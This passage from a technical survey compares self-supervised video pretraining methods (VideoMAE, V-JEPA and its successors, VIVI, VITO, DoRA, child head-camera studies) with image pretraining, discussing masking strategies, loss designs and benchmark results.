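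tokens. At a mask ratio of 90%, about 157 of them stay visible. As in MAE, the encoder processes only these, and a small decoder predicts the normalised pixels of the other 1,411 blocks. Each visible token can exchange information with any other, whichever frame it comes from.

Video needs such a high masking ratio because its time steps repeat much of the same content. In a clip where nothing moves, all eight time steps contain the same picture. If a random mask hides 75% of the patches, as in MAE, the chance that a given patch is hidden in all eight is only 0.75⁸, or about 10%. The other 90% of the picture is visible somewhere in the clip, so the network can fill most gaps by copying. At a ratio of 90%, the share of the picture that is never visible rises to 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

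Real clips contain motion, but it is mostly slow. In *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022) used the same example of a still clip to explain their results with a similar model they developed independently. Masking 90% of each clip worked best. Masking only 50% or 75% gave lower accuracy, even though the encoder processed more of the clip.

Heavy masking also saves computation, as it does in MAE. When Feichtenhofer and colleagues left the masked tokens out of a ViT-L encoder, the computing time for pretraining fell from 141 hours to 24.5, with no loss of accuracy. Loading the videos then became the bottleneck and brought the total to 35.8 hours.

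A ViT-L trained from scratch on Kinetics-400 reached 71.4% accuracy, and the same network reached 84.4% after masked pretraining on the same videos. This 13-point gain is about four times what MAE added for a ViT-L on ImageNet photographs.

### Tubes through the clip

Even if a new random mask hides 90% of the patches at each time step, 57% of a motionless picture is visible in at least one step. Tong and colleagues therefore draw the mask once and apply it to every frame, so each hidden patch forms a tube through the whole clip. In a motionless clip, 90% of the picture then never appears. The network can't copy a hidden patch from an adjacent frame because that patch is hidden there too.

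Masking tubes prevents copying between frames only in areas with little motion. A hand that crosses the picture can move out of a hidden tube and be visible in other frames. To use those frames, the network has to relate the hand's positions at different moments, which should encourage it to learn about motion.

Both groups compared masks by fine-tuning the pretrained encoder, which was a ViT-B for Tong and colleagues and a ViT-L for Feichtenhofer and colleagues. The numbers are top-1 accuracies in per cent.

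| Mask | Ratio | Something-Something-v2, ViT-B | Kinetics-400, ViT-B | Kinetics-400, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes | 75% | 68.0 | 79.8 | not reported |
| Tubes | 90% | 69.6 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Random blocks | 90% | 68.3 | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| Whole frames | 87.5% | 61.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |

Tubes beat random blocks by 1.3 points on Something-Something-v2, where motion matters most. On Kinetics-400, the two groups disagree about which is better, though their models and training recipes also differed. *AdaMAE* (2022) suggests that the best mask depends on the dataset, for example on its frame rate or variety of scenes, but that can't fully explain a disagreement on the same dataset. *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026) reports a gain of about one point from tubes. With pixel targets, tubes seem to help a little, but not in every setting.

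Hiding whole frames lowers accuracy, but the two groups disagree about why. Tong and colleagues think it makes the task too easy, because the network can find matching patches in neighbouring frames. Feichtenhofer and colleagues think it makes the task too hard, because the network has to infer the past and future from a single moment. Their results favour the second explanation. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 79.1% when they left two time steps visible instead of one. If the task had already been too easy, making it easier should have lowered accuracy.

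### VideoMAE's results

VideoMAE can learn from only a few thousand videos. HMDB51, a dataset of 51 human actions, has about 3,500 training clips. A ViT-B trained on them from scratch reached 18.0% accuracy. Pretraining on the same clips without labels raised this to 39.2% with the contrastive method MoCo v3 and to 62.6% with VideoMAE.

The type of video mattered more than the amount. For recognising actions in Something-Something-v2, pretraining on 42,000 videos from that dataset worked as well as pretraining on 240,000 from Kinetics-400 (68.7% and 68.5% accuracy).

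With larger networks and longer training, VideoMAE reached 75.4% on Something-Something-v2 and 87.4% on Kinetics-400 after fine-tuning. On Something-Something-v2, ViT-B scored 69.6% with fine-tuning but only 38.9% when Tong and colleagues froze it and trained a linear probe. MAE also scores lower with a linear probe than with fine-tuning on photographs, though the gap is smaller.

### V-JEPA predicts the features of hidden blocks

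Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, replaced the pixel target with features. Their model, V-JEPA, adapts I-JEPA to video. Let $x$ be the visible tokens of a clip, $y$ the complete clip, $M$ the set of hidden tokens and $m$ the mask tokens, which contain their positions. As before, $f_\theta$ is the encoder, $g_\phi$ the predictor and $f_{\bar\theta}$ the target encoder. Training minimises

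$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \left\lVert\, g_\phi(f_\theta(x), m)_i - \mathrm{sg}\big(f_{\bar\theta}(y)_i\big) \right\rVert_1 .$$

As in I-JEPA, the stop-gradient (sg) and the slowly updated target encoder guard against collapse. The main change to the loss is that it uses absolute instead of squared error, which Bardes and colleagues found more stable. This makes the best prediction the median of the plausible values instead of their mean. They analyze a simplified case where each feature is a single number and the predictor always finds this median. They show that the encoder can then lower the loss only by capturing more information about the clip, which narrows the range of plausible targets. They suggest that the target encoder's slow updates help keep the predictor's output close to the median.

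V-JEPA also hides a few wide tubes, whereas VideoMAE hides many narrow ones. Each mask is made of either eight rectangles that each cover 15% of the frame or two that each cover 70%, extended through all 16 frames. The rectangles can overlap, and on average they hide about 90% of the clip.

Bardes and colleagues tested these masks by training a ViT-L on Kinetics and Something-Something-v2 videos, then fitting attentive probes to the frozen features.

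| Mask | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something-v2 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow random tubes, 90% | 51.5 | 46.4 | 55.6 |
| Large blocks, input from first 6 frames only | 61.3 | 49.8 | 66.9 |
| Large blocks, input from first 12 frames only | 71.9 | 63.6 | 72.2 |
| Large blocks, input from all 16 frames | 72.9 | 67.4 | 72.8 |

Narrow tubes were the best mask for VideoMAE, but they lowered V-JEPA's scores by 21 points on both video tasks. I-JEPA failed in the same way with scattered masks, probably because the hidden patches had visible neighbours. Patches hidden by narrow tubes also have visible neighbours within each frame, while large blocks hide most of those neighbours.

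The two middle rows are closer to frame prediction, since the network has to infer the end of the clip from its beginning. They scored lower, but this isn't strong evidence against predicting forward, because restricting the input to the first frames also gives the encoder less of the clip, especially when it receives only six frames.

### Pixels and features on equal terms

To isolate the effect of the prediction target, Bardes and colleagues trained two ViT-L encoders on the same 2 million videos for 90,000 steps, both with the large-block masks. One predicted normalised pixels and the other predicted features. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each.

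| Target | Kinetics-400, frozen | Something-Something-v2, frozen | ImageNet-1K, frozen | Kinetics-400, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 68.6 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 85.4 |
| Features | 73.7 | 66.2 | 74.8 | 85.6 |

Predicting features did better than predicting pixels on every test, but only the 5.1-point gain on Kinetics-400 is large. The gain almost disappeared after fine-tuning, and it was just as small on Something-Something-v2, the test that depends most on motion. The comparison may slightly favour feature prediction, because large masked blocks suit it and the pixel model might have done better with the narrow tubes that worked for VideoMAE.

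V-JEPA's lead over the published VideoMAE models is larger but harder to interpret. With frozen ViT-H encoders, V-JEPA scored 71.4% on Something-Something-v2, compared with 66.2% for VideoMAE. VideoMAE was trained only on Kinetics-400, while V-JEPA's training set included the unlabelled training videos of Something-Something-v2. In a separate test with a ViT-L, adding those videos to Kinetics raised V-JEPA's score by 4.2 points, so the data may account for much of the 5.2-point lead.

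V-JEPA did better than image encoders on motion but worse on appearance. Its best model scored 72.2% on Something-Something-v2, where DINOv2 scored 50.6%, and 77.4% on ImageNet, where DINOv2 scored 86.2%.

Bardes and colleagues also trained an image generator to turn V-JEPA's predictions into pictures. The generated objects varied from sample to sample, but they moved consistently, and some kept their appearance after another object partly covered them.

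### V-JEPA 2 adds data, size and resolution

V-JEPA 2 (2025) keeps V-JEPA's objective and masks but enlarges almost everything else. It trains on more than 1 million hours of video and about 1 million ImageNet photographs. The training program repeats each photograph 16 times to make a still clip, and these clips make up a quarter of the training samples. V-JEPA 2's ImageNet score, unlike V-JEPA's, therefore doesn't come from training on video alone.

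*V-JEPA 2* reports the effect of four changes on average accuracy across six image and video tasks, starting from a ViT-L with 84.2%.

- Going from 2 million to 22 million training samples added 1.0 point.
- Enlarging the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points.
- Training for 252,000 steps instead of 90,000 added 0.8 points.
- Raising the resolution from 256 to 384 pixels and the clip length from 16 to 64 frames added about 0.7 points, partly because the test clips became larger too.

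Training on large clips throughout would have taken about 60 years on a single graphics processor. The V-JEPA 2 team used small clips for the first 240,000 steps and large ones only for the last 12,000, which cut the time by a factor of 8.4.

They also filtered the largest source, a YouTube collection of 1.4 million hours. A program split the videos into scenes and kept the scenes that resembled four other datasets. For a ViT-L trained on this source alone, the filter raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. Part of that gain may come from training on footage that looks more like the tests, because three of the four datasets (Kinetics, Something-Something-v2 and the instructional video dataset COIN) are also among the six tests. The team did keep the test videos themselves out of the collection.

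### Why the visible tokens lost local detail

V-JEPA 2 recognised actions well but did badly on dense tasks. With a linear layer on frozen features, its ViT-L scored 22.2 on ADE20K segmentation and had a depth error of 0.682 on NYUv2. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to the loss, which is computed only on predictions for hidden tokens.

Suppose a visible token covers a dog's ear, while the dog's legs and the lawn are hidden. The encoder's output for the ear lowers the loss only if it helps the predictor infer the features of the legs and the lawn. Knowing that the picture shows a dog facing left helps, but the exact outline of the ear contributes little. Training therefore doesn't reward the encoder for keeping that outline in the ear's token, and the token can collect information about the whole scene. This becomes a problem after pretraining, when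 the encoder receives complete images.

The predictor already outputs a vector for each visible token, and V-JEPA 2 simply ignores it. V-JEPA 2.1, which appeared in March 2026, adds a context loss that compares these vectors with the target encoder's features too. With $C$ for the set of visible tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctx}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \lambda_i \left\lVert\, g_\phi(f_\theta(x), m)_i - \mathrm{sg}\big(f_{\bar\theta}(y)_i\big) \right\rVert_1, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_i}},$$

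where $d_i$ is the distance, in blocks, from token $i$ to the nearest hidden token. A visible token next to a hidden one gets the full weight $\lambda$, and one four blocks away gets half. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ctx}}$.

The weights matter because visible tokens are much easier to predict than hidden ones. If the loss on visible tokens dominates, the network can lower its total loss largely by passing visible features through the predictor. With the same weight for every visible token, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2 improved the ADE20K score from 22.2 to 29.6 but cut accuracy on Something-Something-v2 from 72.8% to 62.5%. Raising it further to 1 lowered both, to 24.6 and 51.1%. Introducing the visible-token loss gradually and weighting it by distance raised the ADE20K score to 33.8, but accuracy on Something-Something-v2 stayed at 62.5%.

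MAE, SimMIM and Pixio all performed worse when the loss included visible patches. Their target for each visible patch was its own pixels, which the network already had as input. V-JEPA 2.1's target depends on the complete clip, so the network can't copy it directly from the input. Adding visible tokens to the loss still hurt recognition.

### Recovering recognition with several layers

The second change is to apply both losses at four depths of the network. The encoder passes the outputs of three intermediate blocks and its last block to the predictor, which predicts the target encoder's features at all four depths. Bootleg uses a similar method for still images.

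Mur-Labadia and colleagues added their changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes all the changes above it. The ImageNet and Something-Something-v2 columns show accuracy with an attentive probe, and the other two show results with a linear layer.

| Model | ImageNet-1K | Something-Something-v2 | NYUv2 error | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, ViT-L | 82.2 | 72.8 | 0.682 | 22.2 |
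| Context loss | 72.6 | 62.5 | 0.474 | 33.8 |
| Losses at several layers | 80.8 | 72.1 | 0.463 | 38.6 |
| More varied training data | 81.6 | 72.6 | 0.418 | 40.8 |
| Separate input layers for images and video | 81.6 | 72.6 | 0.415 | 41.4 |
| ViT-G with 2 billion parameters | 84.8 | 76.1 | 0.365 | 47.1 |
| Final phase at higher resolution | 85.5 | 77.7 | 0.307 | 47.9 |

The context loss lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost ten points. Adding losses at several layers recovered most of that drop and improved segmentation further. It also brought local detail to the last layer. A segmentation probe on a ViT-L gained 4.2 points from using intermediate layers as well as the last one when trained without these added losses, but only 1.9 points with them, because the score from the last layer alone had risen from 34.9 to 42.0. It is less clear why recognition recovered.

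The next two rows concern the data. Mur-Labadia and colleagues replaced the 1 million ImageNet photographs with the 142 million images collected for DINOv2, and drew more of their video from YouTube and Something-Something-v2. They also stopped turning photographs into still clips and added a separate input layer that cuts each photograph directly into patches, so a 256-pixel photograph becomes 256 tokens instead of 2,048. Each training step uses 2,304 photographs and 128 clips, so about 69% of the tokens, before masking, come from still images. V-JEPA 2.1 is therefore as much an image model as a video model, and its results on photographs don't show what a model can learn from video alone.

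### V-JEPA 2.1 against V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3

The full recipe raised both ImageNet accuracy and the ADE20K score, but the ImageNet gain came from the larger network and higher resolution. Before those two changes, the new ViT-L was still slightly behind V-JEPA 2 on ImageNet and Something-Something-v2. The same is true of the 1-billion-parameter models.

| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet-1K | Something-Something-v2 | NYUv2 error | KITTI error | ADE20K mIoU |
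|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 85.1 | 77.3 | 0.642 | 4.650 | 24.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1 billion | 84.8 | 76.9 | 0.350 | 2.601 | 47.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2 billion | 85.5 | 77.7 | 0.307 | 2.461 | 47.9 |
| DINOv3-H+ | 0.8 billion | 87.9 | 69.8 | 0.352 | 2.635 | 54.8 |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 88.4 | 70.1 | 0.309 | 2.346 | 55.9 |

At equal size, V-JEPA 2.1 nearly halves the depth errors and nearly doubles the segmentation score, but loses less than half a point on each recognition test in the table.

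DINOv3 remains better than V-JEPA 2.1 at recognising objects and segmenting scenes. Mur-Labadia and colleagues list DINOv3 at 88.1% on ImageNet and 54.8 on ADE20K, compared with 85.5% and 47.9 for V-JEPA 2.1. V-JEPA 2.1 leads by more than seven points on Something-Something-v2, although the DINOv3 figures on that benchmark come from a different probe. In depth estimation, V-JEPA 2.1 matches the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 on NYUv2 and trails it on KITTI.

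V-JEPA 2.1 trails DINOv2 on ADE20K, even though both trained on the same 142 million images. DINOv2 scored 49.5 with half as many parameters. A shortage of cluttered scenes in the training images has been suggested as the reason for V-JEPA 2.1's lower score, but it can't explain the gap between the two models, so the training objective probably plays a part as well.

The depth figures also can't be compared with Pixio's, because Yang and colleagues measured a much higher NYUv2 error for DINOv3-H+ with a linear layer (0.559 instead of 0.352).

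V-JEPA 2.1 is strongest at anticipating what someone in a video will do next. In one test, on first-person videos from the Ego4D dataset, the model must predict the next object a person will touch, its location, the action and the time until contact. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 7.71, compared with 6.02 for V-JEPA 2 and 5.68 for the largest DINOv3. All three scores are low because all four parts of a prediction must be right.

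A smaller network can retain much of this performance. A ViT-L trained to match the 2-billion-parameter model's features scored 46.7 on ADE20K and 76.5% on Something-Something-v2, compared with 42.0 and 74.2% for the same design trained from scratch.

These features can also be used for robot planning. A second predictor, trained on 62 hours of robot video, predicts how the features will change when an arm moves, and a planner picks the movements predicted to bring the features closest to those of a goal image. In ten trials of grasping a cup, the success rate was 60% with V-JEPA 2 and up to 80% with V-JEPA 2.1.

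### Trade-offs in small V-JEPA models

*Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (Adhikari, 2026) looked for similar trade-offs in much smaller training runs. It tested 18 variants of V-JEPA, most of which add a loss and some of which change the masks. Each run trained a ViT-B for 30,000 steps with a batch size of 32, which took about seven hours on four GPUs.

One group of variants, trained on the 13,000 videos of UCF-101, used an extra loss that penalised changes in the features from one moment to the next. This raised accuracy by about 1.6 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but lowered it by 2.4 to 2.9 points on Diving-48, a test of distinguishing types of dive. The penalty presumably favours stable properties, such as an object's appearance, over the movements that distinguish dives.

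The other group trained on a mixture of UCF-101, Something-Something-v2 and ImageNet-100. The baseline scored 8.7% on Diving-48, 24.9% on ImageNet-100 and 8.4% on Something-Something-v2. Ten of the 14 variants lost more than five points on ImageNet-100. Predicting how the features would change at the next time step raised the Something-Something-v2 score the most, by 5.0 points, but lowered the ImageNet-100 score by 2.1 points and the Diving-48 score by 1.7. Predicting changes in each patch's average colour lowered the ImageNet-100 score by 13.2 points.

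The most balanced variant divides each feature vector into two halves. An extra loss encourages the first half to stay constant over time, as an object's appearance usually does. The second half has to predict how the features will change, and another term discourages the halves from containing the same information. Training also gives more weight to the tokens the model predicts worst. This variant gained 5.9 points on ImageNet-100 and 3.2 on Something-Something-v2, and lost 0.3 on Diving-48. Without the extra weight on difficult tokens, it lost 10.1 points on ImageNet-100.

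These results are only suggestive. Adhikari ran each variant once, and all the models were far less accurate than a fully trained V-JEPA, so the rankings could change with longer training. As in V-JEPA 2.1's ablation, though, a loss that improves one kind of information in the features can easily damage another.

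## Can video replace collections of still images for learning to recognise objects?

Methods such as SimCLR and DINO learn from altered copies of a photograph, but cropping or recolouring a photograph of a mug can't reveal the mug's far side. A video of someone washing the mug can show it from all sides, as well as tilting, disappearing behind a hand and coming back in different light. The hypothesis is that an encoder can learn from such footage what stays the same about an object through changes that artificial alterations can't imitate, and should then recognise objects better, even in still images.

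Learning from video could also remove the human influence that comes from selecting images. Even when training ignores ImageNet's labels, it uses photographs that people collected to show 1,000 kinds of object in roughly equal numbers, usually with one object dominating the picture.

An encoder may learn more from a video by using how its frames relate over time than by treating them as unrelated photographs. But it might still learn less from the video than from ImageNet's photographs, so that gain alone would not make video a replacement for ImageNet.

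### VIVI gains on average but not on natural photographs

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances*, trained an image encoder on 3.7 million YouTube videos. Their method, VIVI, divides each video into shots, the stretches between cuts. One loss pulls together the features of eight frames from the same shot, taken a second apart, and pushes away those of frames from elsewhere. For the second loss, the network averages the features within each shot, predicts the next shot's average from the earlier ones, and has to pick out the true average from among those of shots in other videos, much as in CPC.

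They tested VIVI by fine-tuning it on the 19 tasks of the VTAB benchmark, with 1,000 labelled examples per task. The natural tasks mostly involve classifying ordinary photographs, such as flowers and pets. The specialised tasks use satellite and medical images, and the structured tasks include counting objects and judging distances. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The exemplar method uses altered copies of single images instead of frames from a shot.

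| Training | ImageNet labels used | Average | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar method on ImageNet photographs | none | 59.5 | 50.5 | 81.4 | 56.4 |
| VIVI | none | 62.5 | 55.9 | 80.9 | 59.1 |
| VIVI with labelled photographs | 10% | 67.2 | 63.3 | 82.6 | 62.9 |
| Supervised training | 100% | 66.4 | 73.5 | 82.5 | 52.1 |
| VIVI with labelled photographs | 100% | 69.4 | 69.9 | 83.3 | 62.1 |

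The exemplar method scored 59.4% on single YouTube frames, almost the same as on ImageNet photographs. Comparing frames within a shot added 1.9 points, and predicting later shots added another 1.2. But when Tschannen and colleagues trained the network to detect how far a picture had been rotated, VIVI scored 58.9%, about two points below the score for the same task on ImageNet photographs. They suggest that black borders, logos and on-screen text reveal the orientation of many video frames.

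When VIVI was also trained to classify ImageNet photographs using 10% of the labels, its average score rose above that of a network trained on all the labels. This average is misleading for object recognition, because VIVI's lead came from the structured tasks, where it scored 10.8 points higher. On natural photographs it scored 10.2 points lower, and it did not match supervised training there even with all the labels.

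### VITO uses videos chosen to resemble ImageNet

In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) suspected that the choice of videos was part of the problem. They used the same contrastive method, MoCLR, to train encoders for the same length of time on single images from several collections, then fine-tuned them for segmentation on PASCAL, a dataset of everyday scenes. Encoders trained on frames from the action dataset Kinetics-700 scored 6.8 points lower than those trained on ImageNet photographs, and encoders trained on frames from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, scored 5 points lower.

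They therefore built a collection called VideoNet. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they retrieved 5,000 clips with the class name or a synonym in the title. They kept a clip only if an image classifier recognised that class in at least one of the first 100 frames. About 1.18 million clips remained, close to the number of photographs in ImageNet. Training on single frames from VideoNet gave better results than training on frames from AudioSet, but worse results than training on ImageNet.

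Their method, VITO, makes up the rest of the difference on segmentation by learning from motion. It takes frames from random moments within 2.56 seconds of a clip and applies a contrastive loss to them. Since objects move between frames, VITO also learns which parts of a frame are worth comparing. If $h_{ij}$ is the feature vector at position $(i,j)$ and a small network $a$ scores each position, the summary of the frame is

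$$\hat{h} = \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,h_{ij}, \qquad m = \mathrm{softmax}(a(h)) .$$

The network computes these weights from one frame at a time, so it must predict which content will still be visible in the other frame and will distinguish this video from others. In one example, it gave most of the weight to a bird and little to the background, which was just as stable but less distinctive.

VITO also needs larger crops. The usual method allows crops as small as 8% of the picture, and two such crops of a busy street may have no object in common. Raising the minimum to 40% improved the PASCAL score by 1.7 points.

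All the encoders below use ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Parthasarathy and colleagues fine-tuned them for segmentation on ADE20K and object detection on COCO, and evaluated them on ImageNet with a linear probe.

| Method | Pretraining data | ADE20K mIoU | COCO detection | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIVI | YouTube videos | 34.2 | 41.3 | 62.6 |
| VITO | VideoNet | 39.4 | 44.0 | 66.2 |
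| MoCLR | ImageNet | 39.2 | 43.9 | 71.4 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 39.0 | 44.3 | 75.3 |

VITO closed the gap on segmentation and detection, but trailed DINO by 9.1 points at classifying photographs.

VITO's training also relied indirectly on labels, because the classifier that filtered VideoNet was trained on ImageNet labels. But its segmentation score depended more on the training method than on the filtered videos. In shorter runs, VITO scored 39.2 on ADE20K when trained on VideoNet and 38.5 when trained on AudioSet, which had no such filter. MoCLR trained on VideoNet scored 37.5.

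### One long walk through Venice

An encoder can learn a surprising amount from a single video. In *Is ImageNet worth 1 video?*, Venkataramanan, Rizve and colleagues (2023) collected ten videos, each filmed in one take, nine of people walking through cities and one of a safari. They trained a ViT-S on about 200,000 frames from the walk through Venice.

Their method, DoRA, extends DINO by following objects through eight frames a second apart. A ViT runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side, and different heads often focus on different objects. DoRA picks three heads in the first frame and turns the patches each one attends to into a vector $p_i$. An extra step keeps the three from covering the same object. To find object $i$ in a later frame $t$, DoRA compares $p_i$ with the vectors $K_t$ that the attention layer uses to match that frame's patches:

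$$T_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(p_i K_t^\top / \sqrt{d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The result is a map of where the object probably is. DoRA multiplies the frame by this map, which fades out everything else, and the student has to match the teacher's output for the whole frame.

The table compares fine-tuned encoders after 100 and 300 epochs of pretraining.

| Training | Images or frames | ADE20K, 100 epochs | ADE20K, 300 epochs | COCO, 100 epochs | COCO, 300 epochs |
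|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ImageNet | 1.3 million | 33.9 | 38.2 | 39.9 | 42.4 |
| DINO, Venice | 0.2 million | 32.4 | not reported | 37.1 | not reported |
| DINO, ten videos | 1.5 million | 34.1 | not reported | 38.3 | not reported |
| DoRA, Venice | 0.2 million | 35.4 | 37.5 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| DoRA, ten videos | 1.5 million | 36.9 | 38.7 | 40.7 | 43.7 |

After 100 epochs, DoRA trained on one video beat DINO trained on ImageNet by 1.5 points at segmentation. After 300 epochs, it was 0.7 points behind, so part of its early lead came from stopping DINO's training too soon. When trained on all ten videos, DoRA stayed ahead on both tasks.

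Models trained on video were much weaker at recognition. With a linear probe on ImageNet, DoRA scored 45.4% after training on the Venice video, against 33.8% for DINO trained on the same video. DoRA scored 45.3% after training on all ten videos. DINO scores 77.3% when trained on ImageNet. That model was a larger ViT-B and trained for longer, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap.

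*Video Self-Distillation for Single-Image Encoders* (Simon, Kim and Yeom, 2025) predicts the next frame's features instead of tracking objects. DINO's student receives one frame of the Venice video and learns to predict the teacher's output for every patch half a second later. An extra network of two attention blocks makes the prediction and is discarded after training, so the encoder still processes one image at a time. A second loss compares crops of the same frame, as in ordinary DINO.

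This method scored 36.4 on ADE20K, against 35.0 for DoRA and 31.7 for DINO on separate frames. Much of the gain over DINO came from how the frames were cropped rather than from their order in time. When Simon and colleagues cut a region covering 5% to 20% of each frame before making DINO's usual crops, DINO's score rose to 35.1, slightly above DoRA's. Predicting the next frame added about another 1.3 points on ADE20K and 0.2 on COCO. Simon and colleagues did not report ImageNet accuracy.

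### Video from children's head cameras

Young children learn to recognise objects from continuous experience rather than from large collections of photographs. The SAYCam dataset contains a small sample of that experience, with 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 31 months. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) showed that general self-supervised methods can learn high-level visual categories from this footage.

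Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained a ViT-B with DINO on frames from the recordings and tested it on nine classification and segmentation tasks. For each task, they divided its score by the score of the same network trained on ImageNet.

| Pretraining data | Average share of the ImageNet model's score |
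|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.6% |
| One child, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Kinetics-700 clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| 10% of ImageNet | 69.7% |

About 128,000 ImageNet photographs were thus as useful for training as 194 hours of video from one child's life, or about 3.5 million frames at the five per second that Orhan and Lake used. The encoders trained on children's video also gave more weight to backgrounds. Orhan and Lake suggest that learning to ignore backgrounds may require seeing objects against many different ones, which a child's home doesn't offer.

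These encoders learned from separate frames. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning from frames in sequence helps. The team trained two ViT-H masked autoencoders on the same child's recordings, one on single frames and one on 16-frame clips, then fine-tuned both with 2% of the ImageNet labels. The video model scored 69% and the image model 57%. The video model also did better on altered pictures, averaging 34% against 30%. Its lead was largest on stylised images and sketches, which suggests that it relied more on shape and less on texture.

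This is strong evidence for learning from changes over time, with two reservations. Orhan and colleagues hid 90% of the video model's input during training and 80% of the image model's, and they mention this difference as a possible cause of the result. The video model also needs clips as input, so they repeated each photograph 16 times. That gives it eight times as many tokens per picture as the image model, and the extra computation may help too.

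In *HVM-1*, Orhan (2024) trained the same kind of model on a larger scale, using nearly 5,000 hours of video, mostly from head cameras worn by adults. It again recognised ImageNet objects better than image models trained on the same footage, though Orhan cautions that learning rates and batch sizes differed slightly between the two.

### Video and image encoders on ImageNet

The largest encoders allow a more direct comparison with image training. The NExT-Vid paper by Li and colleagues lists results for many frozen encoders. The photographs column refers to pretraining.

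| Encoder | Parameters | Photographs used | ImageNet-1K | Something-Something-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 630 million | all images | 80.9 | not listed |
| I-JEPA | 630 million | all images | 84.4 | 50.0 |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | all images | 86.2 | 50.6 |
| VideoMAE | 630 million | none | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| V-JEPA | 630 million | none | 75.9 | 71.4 |
| Toto | 1 billion | ImageNet, with video | 75.3 | not listed |
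| NExT-Vid | 1.1 billion | ImageNet, with video | 81.4 | 69.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | ImageNet, with video | 84.6 | 75.3 |

In this table, V-JEPA and I-JEPA have the same number of parameters and similar objectives, as do VideoMAE and MAE. On ImageNet, V-JEPA trails I-JEPA by 8.5 points and VideoMAE trails MAE by 8.6. On Something-Something-v2, V-JEPA leads I-JEPA by more than 21 points.

Bardes and colleagues reported that V-JEPA's standard ViT-H model scored 75.9% on ImageNet. A version trained at a resolution of 384 pixels reached 77.4%, and using a probe with two layers instead of one raised that to 77.9%. This is still 6.5 points behind I-JEPA.

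The table's scores also don't all come from the same evaluation, although its caption describes one attentive probe for every encoder. It lists iGPT at 72.0%, the linear-probe score from iGPT's own paper. Other scores probably come from earlier papers too, in which case V-JEPA 2's score benefits from its larger probe. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but the gap of more than eight points between the matched pairs is harder to dismiss.

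V-JEPA 2 scores slightly above I-JEPA and so appears to close that gap, but it trained on ImageNet photographs as well as video. Toto and NExT-Vid did too, and NExT-Vid went through each of its 1.28 million photographs about 80 times. These models' scores therefore can't establish that video alone is enough.

Some video models still start from image training. *FRAME* (2025) presents a video encoder for dense tasks that learns from pretrained image encoders. It notes that image encoders often beat video-specific ones even on video tasks, especially dense ones.

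### Why ImageNet is hard to replace

Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a long video contains far less variety than its number of frames suggests. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained DINO on different videos and sets of clips of equal total duration. A linear probe on ImageNet reached 40.7% with Kinetics clips, which come from many different videos, but only 33.8% with a video of a walk through Venice. In the *HVM-1* experiments, training on 1,330 hours of short, varied YouTube clips led to slightly better object recognition than training on nearly 5,000 hours of mostly head-camera video at the same resolution.

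Large collections of photographs have a similar problem if they aren't carefully selected. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' tests, JFT's 300 million photographs also gave worse segmentation than ImageNet. Pixio likewise classified ImageNet photographs better after pretraining on ImageNet than on a far larger set of web images. Some of the advantage of image encoders therefore comes from ImageNet in particular, and from testing on the kind of picture they trained on.

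The cleanest tests of the data keep the method and network fixed. DINO trained on frames from ten walking videos matched DINO trained on a similar number of ImageNet images at segmentation, but scored 1.6 points lower at detection. DINO trained on children's video did about as well as DINO trained on a tenth of ImageNet. These tests treat frames as separate photographs, so they don't measure what a model could learn from motion. V-JEPA and VITO do use motion and still score well below image encoders on ImageNet, but their training differs from that of the image encoders in more than the data.

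So far, video without photographs can rival ImageNet as training data for segmentation and detection, but not for classifying photographs. The classification result changes when the test images come from video. Parthasarathy and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a classifier on top of it using ImageNet photographs, and tested it on video frames. VITO recognised 70.6% of the objects and DINO 65.2%. When the classifier also had to be right on the neighbouring frames, VITO's score fell to 57.2% and DINO's to 52.0%.

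## What information do the learned features hold, and why?

Masked autoencoders (MAEs) recognise objects much better after fine-tuning than with a linear probe. The ViT-L that He and colleagues used in most of their tests scored 84.9% after fine-tuning and 73.5% with a linear probe, so the features seem to hold class information that a linear layer can't use.

### Class information that a linear layer misses

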